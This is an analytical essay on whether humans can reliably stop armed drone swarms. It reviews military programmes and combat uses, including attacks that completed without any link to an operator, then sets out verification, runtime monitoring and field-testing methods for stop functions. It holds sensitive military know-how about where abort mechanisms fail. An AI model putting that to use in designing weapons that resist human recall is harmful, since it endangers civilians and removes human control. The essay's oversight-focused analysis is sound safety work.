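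One drone behaved abnormally during the flight. The team took manual control of it, removed it from its group and landed it, then launched an extra aircraft to bring the total back to 50. Chung and colleagues don't specify what went wrong or whether the drone had stopped responding to group orders. Its position reports stopped once someone switched it off on the ground, so it looks the same in the radio data as a drone that crashed, and the team knew it hadn't crashed only because a person had landed it.

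### Why individual override does not scale

Manual override worked in 2015 because only one of 51 drones needed it. The team had prepared 68 aircraft and credited the low number of faults to careful checks before take-off. At the same fault rate, about ten drones in a swarm of 500 would need manual override, possibly all at the same time.

In earlier trials, operators using conventional controls became overloaded with more than five or six drones, so 50 drones would need nine or ten operators. Flying them by hand is harder still. If a pilot needed two minutes to take over and land each drone, landing all 50 would take 100 minutes, twice their battery life. More pilots would help, but each would need a working link to a different drone and a way to avoid the other drones on the approach.

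An override radio is still useful for an isolated fault, particularly if it doesn't depend on the software that failed. It offers little protection against a common-cause failure that affects every drone.

Even an orderly group landing is slow. The drones took off 33.5 seconds apart on average, so launching all 50 took just over 28 minutes. They then flew together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds, after which the first drone had been in the air for about 38 minutes and had roughly 12 minutes of battery left. If the drones landed at the same interval, the last would touch down about 27 minutes after the first. The operator would have to land them roughly in the order they took off, or the earliest ones would run out of power while waiting.

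### American programmes since 2015

Later research at the same school concentrated on what a swarm should do during a mission. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018) divides missions into phases, tactics and smaller steps. Its sixteen tactics include attacking, tracking and harassing. None is an order to halt or hold fire, although a step within a tactic could include one. The closest tactic to a stop is "egress", in which the swarm leaves the area.

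By then, Chung was a programme manager at DARPA. The agency's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme aimed eventually to let one pilot steer 250 drones through a mock city, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. It ran swarm tactics in a virtual environment based on a game. The article doesn't explain how the pilot would stop the drones.

DARPA's CODE programme for drones that collaborate under jamming planned a low-bandwidth link that could carry a stop order. The link was a design target, so it is not evidence that CODE's drones responded to such an order in flight.

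In a 2021 test, the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme dropped four small bombs that communicated to decide which would hit which target. Scientific American mentions no way to call them off. A falling bomb cannot circle or return, so a stop order could at best steer it somewhere safer or keep it from exploding.

The most relevant recent test took place on 13 January 2026 at a military range in Florida. One operator directed three armed drones, which hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Auterion, which supplied the software, announced the result. Army Recognition reports that the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach.

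It is unclear whether the operator could still abort a drone during that final approach. All three drones struck together, so an order sent slightly too late would have stopped none of them.

Auterion's Meier told Resilience Media that the company had demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps and expected to use far more. The figure of 22 is the company's own count of drones flown and does not show how many would have stopped on command.

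Other forces are moving from trials towards regular use. The US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2026), reports a demonstration in which Shield AI's software flew two uncrewed jets. The Norwegian Army has received its first swarm drones (FFI, *The Army has received its first swarm drones*). FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, first flew a version of that swarm in 2020, and military personnel tested it in a winter exercise in 2024. A swarm can reach milestones like these without anyone ever having ordered it to stop mid-task.

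### Swarmer in Ukraine

The clearest public description of a stop function in an armed swarm is of software made by Swarmer, a US-based startup. The Wall Street Journal reported on Ukrainian forces' use of the software, and *Drone Swarms Go to War* summarises that reporting.

A typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The crew is a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator sets a target zone, watches video from the reconnaissance drone and orders strikes on targets marked in it. The drones then decide when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, battery life and remaining bombs. They keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

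Firstpost, which also draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in which three drones chose together when to strike and attacked without direct human intervention. The two accounts are consistent if a person chose the target and left the timing to the drones.

The operator can abort a mission. To make enemy interference harder, the operator can also limit transmissions to the swarm to one a minute. If an abort order has to wait for the next scheduled transmission, an operator who notices a mistake just after one transmission must wait almost a minute to send the order. In that time, two bombers that each drop one bomb every ten seconds could drop twelve bombs.

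A late abort could still prevent most of the attack, because two full bombers carry up to 50 bombs between them and each drop is a new commitment point, whereas a single-use drone has only one. The drones also follow a rule to keep attacking until they recognise success, so a drone that fails to recognise a destroyed target may continue bombing it. A limit on the number of bombs per target would contain that error even if the abort never arrived.

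Expiring authority also works less well when transmissions are infrequent. With one heartbeat a minute, a 60-second permission could lapse after a single lost message. A five-minute permission would cover five heartbeats, and if half of all messages were lost independently, the chance of losing all five would be about 3 per cent. But a bomber that missed an abort could go on attacking for up to five minutes. The reporting doesn't make clear whether Swarmer's drones have any such limit, or what they do when they lose contact.

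Swarmer had designed its software for up to 690 drones, had tested it with up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100. One Ukrainian officer's unit had used the technology more than 100 times, but experience with three drones is a poor guide to stopping hundreds. If each drone independently has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a single broadcast, the chance that all of them receive it is 86 per cent for three drones, 28 per cent for 25 and practically zero for 690.

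*Drone Swarms Go to War* describes swarms as a staple of the Ukrainian battlefield. But a CSIS study that The Decoder reported in 2026 found that people still make the attack decisions and that true swarms are still a long way off. Groups usually have three drones, which fits the CSIS assessment better.

### Attacks that did not need a link

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, trucks parked near Russian airbases released 117 Ukrainian quadcopters, which operators piloted remotely towards long-range bombers. According to Scientific American, onboard software took over if the signal lagged, failed or was jammed. Its developers had trained it on images of bombers to recognise where to strike. When the camera view matched a target, the drone accelerated to full power and hit it. Ukraine's security service claims to have hit 41 aircraft, while by conservative counts a dozen or more bombers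 were destroyed.

A pilot with a working link could presumably have turned a drone away. Once the link failed, no recall order could reach the drone, and its default was to complete the attack. Scientific American does not describe a recall command or establish whether a pilot could regain control if the signal returned. A drone that switched to this default only because the signal lagged might still have been within radio range but no longer responding to commands.

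Recalling the whole attack could have required 117 separate orders. The drones may not have communicated with one another, in which case they were closer to a salvo than a swarm. Completing the attack by default was less dangerous than it would be over a town, because the drones were looking for large military aircraft on military bases.

Iran's Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, follows waypoints that its crew loads before launch, and it usually cannot receive a new route afterwards. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones, including Shahed-136s, 1,700 kilometres towards Israel. Iran would generally have been unable to recall the Shaheds, even while they were still hours from their targets. Some of Russia's Shaheds, however, have reportedly carried communication equipment.

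Nobody could intervene in the attack near Bakhmut either, if the drone maker's account is correct. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front in a "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the trial took place in 2024 and the company has not repeated it.

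By that account, nobody could have recalled the ten drones or learned of a mistake before the piloted drones arrived. The only apparent limits on the attack were the area the crew had chosen and the drones' battery life. The evidence comes mainly from one man describing his own product. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the attack as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. It is also unclear whether the ten drones coordinated, so they may not have been a swarm.

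Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026). If that step is approving each attack, someone could refuse. Refusing 64 attacks one at a time might take too long, so a single order to hold fire would still be useful.

A better-documented case involves a single Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators who examined it found that it had been flying without a link to an operator, Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. No stop order could have reached it, and limiting it to one type of target did not protect people along its flight path.

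### The Swedish strike test

In a January 2026 test in Sweden, reported in the press that September, a pilot stood by throughout with an open link to a small drone but never took over. A person started the mission with a button. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), the drone detected several objects on a test range and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it.

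*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. As with any area limit, the drone could still have attacked the wrong vehicle inside the boundary, and the standby pilot was there to prevent that. The pilot did not intervene, so the test does not show how quickly an intervention would have worked.

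The software came from Scaleout, a Swedish company in a NATO programme for defence startups. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed an 89 per cent probability that the drone had identified a military vehicle, and an automatic strike followed. If every identification had that probability of being correct, about one in nine would be wrong.

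Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) differs somewhat from InternetUA's account of a winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga. It names a different model of drone and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as targets. It also emphasises that the drone can operate without a network, whereas InternetUA reports a continuous connection. The two accounts may describe different flights, or the link may have been there only for safety. InternetUA notes that BAE Systems Bofors, which held the event, did not mention a strike in its press release.

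Scaleout describes no stop function. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Unless a stop order deletes or blocks that stored target, the drone might resume its pursuit. The drone can also switch to a more valuable target that appears during a mission, so withdrawing one target may just send it to another.

The drone shares its detections with other drones when it has a link, and Scaleout plans for swarms that hand targets to one another. A target recorded before a stop could therefore be passed to another drone after the stop. Scaleout can also update the recognition software across a whole swarm automatically, so a bad update could give every drone the same fault.

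### Stop routes compared

None of the accounts above gives a measured time or success rate for stopping an armed swarm. In the table, "not established" means that these accounts do not provide the information, either because it is not public or because it has appeared elsewhere.

| System | Units | Stop route | Lost-link behaviour | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50, unarmed | Group orders to land, automatic fallback to circling, and individual override | Failsafe locations and a boundary in the autopilot; exact response not established | Good: a detailed research paper with radio data, but no stop test |
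| OFFSET | Goal of 250 | Not established | Not established | Weak: a magazine's description of the goal |
| CODE | Not established | Not established; developers planned for a low-bandwidth link to a commander | Designed to collaborate under jamming; response to a complete loss not established | Weak: a design target |
| Golden Horde, 2021 | 4 bombs | Not established | Not established | Limited: a magazine's account of a real test |
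| Auterion test, January 2026 | 3, armed; the company claims 22 in other demonstrations | Operator authorises force; later abort not established | Not established | Limited: a live test that the company announced |
| Swarmer | Usually 3; tested with up to 25; designed for 690 | Operator can abort, but transmits only once a minute | Not established | Moderate: newspaper reporting that includes a user's account |
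| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 | Individual pilots, while the link worked | Onboard software completes the attack | Moderate on the attack, weak on recall |
| Bakhmut attack, 2024 | 10 | None, according to the maker | Attacks without any link | Weak: mainly the maker's own account |
| Swedish test, January 2026 | 1 | Standby pilot, not used | Designed to continue the attack alone | Limited: press and company accounts that differ |

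## Testing whether a swarm will stop

A developer who wanted to publish a success rate for stopping an armed swarm would probably begin with single drones, which are cheap to test. A tester sends the stop order, checks that the drone holds its fire, and repeats this a few hundred times. These trials catch faulty radios and frozen software, but they don't test any of the interactions between drones.

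### Why testing each drone is not enough

Suppose each drone, when told to land, first waits for any drone within 20 metres to descend. A drone tested alone lands at once. Three drones flying close together may each wait for the others, so none lands, even though all three passed the test and none is faulty.

Testers can't look for such problems by trying every combination of drone states. If each drone can be searching, approaching a target, diving, circling or spent, two drones have 25 combinations, ten have almost 10 million, and a hundred have about 10^70. Engineers call this growth the state-space explosion. Timing adds more cases, because a drone that receives the stop order just before winning an auction refuses the target, while one that receives it just after has to give the target up.

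In an overview from about 2014, IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, traces part of the difficulty to how people design swarms. Requirements usually apply to the group, but the developer writes software for the individual robot. *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, by Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, calls the usual method "code-and-fix" because the developer keeps changing and retesting the robots until the group behaves as intended. This method produces evidence that a swarm can perform its mission, but little evidence about what happens when someone interrupts it.

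According to Verbruggen, engineers can verify that each unit meets its specification, but they can't verify the swarm's collective behaviour from the units' programming. Mathematical models of the whole swarm often fail in practice because units act at slightly different times, make some choices at random and lack information about the rest of the swarm. Designers add the randomness to keep all the units from doing the same thing at once.

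Verbruggen draws a more direct warning from *Swarm robotics* (2013), a review of the field by Brambilla, Ferrante and colleagues. In Verbruggen's paraphrase, it may be difficult to control a swarm once it is operating, or to abort its mission if it acts in a dangerous or unpredicted way. This is a judgement by engineers rather than an experimental result, and it fits some designs better than others. The group's response is hard to predict if an operator can influence the swarm only by adjusting its spacing rules, but it matters much less if each drone individually obeys a signed order to hold fire.

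### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester sends the order in n independent trials of a single drone, and the drone stops every time. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is approximately

p = 3 / n.

After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 per cent. That may be low enough for a single drone, but not for a swarm of a hundred. The table shows how many clean trials a tester needs for a given chance of a complete stop, if drones fail independently.

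| Chance that all 100 drones stop | Highest acceptable miss rate per drone | Clean single-drone trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 90% | 1 in 950 | 2,800 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000.

Testing the whole swarm gives stronger evidence for the same number of individual stops. If a hundred drones all stop in each of 300 independent flights, which is 30,000 individual stops, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 swarm stops will be incomplete. The calculation no longer assumes that the drones in a swarm fail independently. The result also covers deadlocks and other group failures, as long as the test flights resemble real missions closely enough to trigger them.

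### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a developer tests single drones 3,000 times a day for ten days, and every drone stops. The 30,000 successful trials appear to show that a drone fails to stop less than once in 10,000 attempts. But radio interference may block every order on some days, and the test covered only ten. Ten days without such interference give 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs on fewer than about 26 per cent of days.

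Software causes the same problem. If every trial uses the same version, a bug that appears only after six hours of continuous running may never show up in short tests, no matter how many are run. It could then disable the stop function on every drone during a long operation.

Single-drone tests also can't show whether drones will fail separately or all at once. Suppose each drone misses 1 order in 10,000, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects all hundred drones at once. The whole swarm will then ignore about 1 order in 100,000. If every miss were independent, the chance of ten or more drones missing the same order would be less than 1 in 10^26. A tester who flies one drone at a time would measure 1 in 10,000 in both cases.

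Testers have to vary whatever the drones have in common, such as the site, the weather, the software version, the length of the flight and the ground transmitter. They also need to cause some shared failures deliberately, because waiting for rare ones would take too long.

### Generating every sequence of events

Ordinary simulations sample what might happen. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, used a method called Monterey Phoenix, which generates every possible sequence of events up to a size limit. It has four steps:

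1. The modeller lists what each participant can do, including any choices and repetitions. The participants here are an operator, a swarm and the surroundings.
2. The modeller adds rules that connect them. For example, the operator must order the mission before a drone can begin it.
3. The software generates every sequence that obeys the rules. A limit called the scope caps how many times anything can repeat, and so how many drones there can be.
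4. A person inspects the sequences, or writes a check that flags unwanted ones.

Revill gives the example of an air battle with one drone on each side. Each drone either survives or is lost, so there are four possible outcomes. The number of sequences rises steeply as the scope increases.

Modellers justify small scopes with the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most design errors already appear in small examples. Kristin Giammarco, Revill's thesis adviser, had tested it on another model with scopes from 3 to 20 and found no behaviour at 20 that was absent at 3.

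Revill applied the method to a search-and-rescue swarm of small fixed-wing Zephyr II drones. The model covers seven failures, which Revill ranked roughly by how drastic the last resort for each one is.

| Rank | Failure | First response | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control surface, such as a rudder, stops working | Reboot its controller, then move it through its full range | Controlled crash |
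| 2 | The autopilot fails | The operator takes manual control | Controlled crash |
| 3 | The drone loses satellite navigation | Try to reconnect | Controlled crash after 20 seconds |
| 4 | The drone leaves its permitted area | The operator takes manual control | Controlled crash |
| 5 | The drone loses its ground station | The operator takes manual control | Land automatically |
| 6 | The link to the camera or other payload fails | Reboot the payload's controller | Return, or land if the ground link has also failed |
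| 7 | Fuel or battery runs low early | Return to launch | Land automatically |

The drone returns to its launch point if the first response to any of the top five failures works, and resumes its search if rebooting restores the payload. The ranking is for unarmed aircraft. A controlled crash may be a reasonable last resort for a 2.5-kilogram search drone, but not for a drone carrying a warhead over a market.

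The fifth row is inconsistent, because an operator can't take manual control of a drone through a failed link. That response needs a separate radio. In the model itself, the drone instead tries to reconnect for two minutes and then lands.

### Two versions of "return to launch"

Revill first modelled the failures one at a time, and "return to launch" looked right for each. Revill found a conflict only when bringing the failures together to rank them. After leaving its permitted area, a drone deleted all its waypoints before returning, because a wrong waypoint might have caused the breach. After losing its payload, it returned without deleting them. Revill replaced these two versions of "return to launch" with one that suited every failure.

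A stop order could hide the same kind of conflict. If one programmer's "return" function erases the old route and another's only interrupts it, a drone might resume the old route after a reboot. Testing each function alone could miss this, so all faults and orders that lead to the same end state should use the same routine.

The sequences for low fuel also showed drones returning just after they had found a possible survivor. Revill therefore proposed letting the operator keep a drone over the person until its fuel ran out, or having another drone relieve it. That makes sense in a rescue, where finding the person matters more than saving the drone. In an armed swarm, both ideas could make a stop less reliable. No unit should be able to treat its mission as too important to interrupt, and a relief rule could send a fresh drone to attack in place of one the operator has stopped.

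### What small models leave out

Revill found that failures were hard to trace in a model of the full mission, so he or she reduced it to its main interactions. The model of a lost ground link has one ground station per drone, and Revill leaves messages between drones for future research. The rules also make every drone end its mission after the operator's recovery order, so no sequence can include a drone that never receives the order, which is the failure that matters most for stopping a swarm.

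The small scope hypothesis is a weak guide to problems that appear only in large swarms, such as the unfinished hierarchies in Zhu and colleagues' simulations and the traffic jams in Horaira's. A model with three drones could reveal two conflicting versions of "return", but it could not reveal either of these problems.

The software also combines only events that someone has listed. A large sea hawk attacked and disabled a small drone during a demonstration for senior officials at a military exercise in 2010. Revill points out that a modeller might have to include wildlife as a participant to discover such an event.

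The rules can contain errors. In the thesis's appendix, the rule for lost satellite navigation is missing the symbol that separates alternatives, so taken literally, it allows a drone to make a controlled crash, then regain its signal and return home. This may be a copying error. A check that no drone flies after crashing would catch it, but only if someone thought to write that check.

### What formal verification can prove

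Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model always has a stated property. In model checking, a common technique, software examines every state the model can reach. If any state violates the property, the software shows how the model reached it. Brambilla's doctoral thesis, *Formal methods for the design and analysis of robot swarms* (2014), uses model checking to design and verify swarms.

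Tracking every drone separately soon becomes impossible as a swarm grows. One solution is to count how many drones are in each state, ignoring which ones they are. For a hundred drones with five states, this reduces about 10^70 combinations to 4,598,126. Researchers can then use a Markov chain, a model with a fixed probability for each change of state, to calculate, for example, the chance that every drone has stopped within ten seconds.

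IRIDIA lists Markov chains among the methods researchers have used to verify properties of robot swarms. The result from a Markov chain holds only if the probabilities are right and drones in the same state are interchangeable. Ten drones behind a hill are not interchangeable with ninety in the open, so the modeller has to give the two groups separate states, which increases the number of combinations again.

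Coppola's *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* models a swarm from the viewpoint of an individual robot. The model describes how that robot's observations are likely to change under a given set of rules, and Coppola uses such models to analyse, verify and improve the behaviour. This avoids tracking the whole swarm, but a property verified in the model holds for the real swarm only if the model correctly represents how neighbouring robots affect one another.

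It matters whether a stopping property depends on the network. "Every drone eventually receives the order" can't be proved without assuming that messages eventually get through, and that assumption is false for a drone that stays behind a ridge until its battery dies. "No drone begins an attack more than 60 seconds after the last heartbeat was sent" depends only on each drone's timer, weapon control and ability to reject false or old heartbeats. If engineers prove that one drone meets this limit whatever messages its neighbours send, the proof holds for every drone of that design, and so for a swarm of any size.

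This is an exception to the rule that tests of single units don't settle how the group behaves, because each drone can satisfy the property regardless of what the others do. Engineers can't prove in the same way that ninety drones will return without colliding, since each drone's safety depends on where the others fly.

### Monitors that override a controller

Some drones use learned controllers, software that developers train on examples or by trial and error instead of writing every rule. Nobody can determine how such a controller will respond to a stop order by inspecting the numbers inside it, which may run to millions. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by checking the controller's actions during flight. If an action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a simpler fallback, such as circling.

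In 2026, Phillips and colleagues used this idea in collision checks, and Horaira used it in a collision-avoidance filter. Neither study tested a stop order, but a monitor could guard weapon release in a similar way.

A monitor can guarantee that a drone stays within a limit only if it has accurate information, a safe fallback is available, and it acts early enough. Suppose a drone dives at 51 metres per second, needs three seconds to pull up, and has a monitor that checks once a second. The monitor must intervene at least four seconds before impact, about 204 metres away, because waiting for the next check could leave too little time to pull up.

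The monitor also enforces only the limits that its designers can express. "Release nothing after a stop order" is easy to state and check, but to enforce "attack only military vehicles", the monitor would have to recognise a bus at least as well as the controller does. If both use the same camera and similar recognition software, they may make the same mistake.

### Whether stopping is easier to verify than the mission

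Holding fire is simpler than carrying out a mission, which requires a swarm to find targets, divide them among its drones, navigate and avoid collisions in places its designers have never seen. To hold fire, each drone only has to keep its own weapon from firing, so a designer can put the stop function in a small separate circuit with its own receiver and timer and a switch on the weapon's power supply. The switch closes, supplying power to the weapon, only if the drone's permission is still valid and no stop order is in force.

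Those two conditions give four combinations, and only one of them supplies power. Even with a timer that counts down 60 seconds in tenths of a second, the core of the circuit has only about 1,200 states. Engineers can check all of them, and they don't have to repeat the work when someone retrains the target-recognition software. They still have to verify the signature check and the wiring, but both are much simpler to verify than a mission.

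The argument is convincing for holding fire, but much less convincing for landing or returning, which require navigation and coordination. It also doesn't cover everything a unit can do after its weapon loses power. A drone diving at 51 metres per second can still hit a car, and a circling one can still pass targets to an artillery battery.

The main objection is that the circuit is never entirely separate, because it is on the same aircraft and is exposed to the same weather and jamming as the rest of the drone.

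| Shared part | How the stop could fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Radio channel | The order doesn't arrive | Permission that lapses without a message |
| Battery | The circuit loses power | A switch that opens when it has no power |
| Clock | Permission never lapses | A separate clock for the timer |
| Navigation | The drone attacks outside its permitted area | Holding fire when the position is uncertain |
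| Airframe | Heat or vibration makes the switch stick shut | Two different types of switch in series |

Designers can make a weapon switch off when it loses messages or power. A stuck switch or a stopped clock is worse because it leaves the weapon on. Adding a second switch helps, but less so when one cause can make both fail. If each switch fails to open once in 100 orders, two independent switches would both fail once in 10,000 orders. If a tenth of each switch's failures have a cause that affects both, they would fail together about once in 900 orders.

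Communication links were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst US military drone crashes, according to a Washington Post investigation that Revill cites. A stop mechanism that works only over a good link would therefore be least dependable when a drone was already in trouble.

The circuit can also cause a mission to fail by wrongly cutting a weapon's power. If this happened once in every 1,000 flying hours, a swarm of a hundred drones on one-hour missions would lose a weapon about every tenth mission. Most commanders could accept that rate for cheap attack drones, but the designer would need a lower one for interceptors protecting troops.

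### What a convincing field trial would include

A field trial should use inert warheads and at least as many drones as the force intends to fly together. It should include the situations where a stop is most likely to fail.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clear radio channel | How many drones obey under good conditions |
| Jamming before and during the order | Whether permission lapses on time |
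| A group behind a hill that later rejoins the swarm | Whether the group stops, and whether its old tasks restart other drones |
| Drones at several stages of a dive | How late each drone can still abort |
| Loss of a leader or relay as the order goes out | Whether a replacement continues the old mission |
| A stop for thirty drones while seventy continue | Whether the seventy take over the stopped drones' targets |
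| A frozen main computer on several drones | Whether the separate stop circuit works by itself |

The operator shouldn't know in advance when the fault will occur. Timing should start when the swarm begins to malfunction, so that the result includes the time the operator takes to notice and decide. A second measurement, from the stop order to each drone's end state, would show how much of the delay came from the machines rather than the operator.

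The testers also need a way to count missed units that doesn't rely on the swarm's radios. Each drone can carry a recorder that logs when the order arrived and what the drone did next, and cameras or radar on the range can track its flight. A drone that sends no report should count as missed until its recorder or the tracking data proves otherwise.

Testers should count drones already past their commitment point separately, and should define that point before the trial. If a safety pilot has to rescue a drone that did not follow the order, that drone also counts as missed, even if it lands undamaged.

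An average miss rate would hide whether drones fail to stop one at a time or together. Suppose two swarms of a hundred drones each go through 100 test stops, and each swarm has ten failures in total. In the first swarm, one drone fails to stop in each of ten flights, while in the second, ten drones fail in a single flight. Both have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but the second probably has a common-cause failure that could keep far more than ten drones from stopping next time. Testers should therefore publish the number of drones that failed to stop in every flight, along with the conditions.

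A tester needs 59 flights without an incomplete stop to be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of stops will be complete. Testing each of the seven conditions this way would take 413 flights of the full swarm. Stopping and restarting the swarm several times per flight would save money, but those stops would not be independent trials because they would share the same weather, software and batteries.

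Few programmes could afford that many flights, so most of the evidence will have to come from bench tests of the stop circuit and from simulation. The flights can test the simulation's assumptions. If it predicts that two drones behind a hill will miss the stop command, and nine miss it in the trial, its model of the radio links is probably wrong, and thousands of successful simulated stops become much weaker evidence. The developer would have to correct the model and rerun the simulations. A software update that changes how drones communicate or share tasks calls for new flights, because the earlier results came from a swarm that behaved differently.
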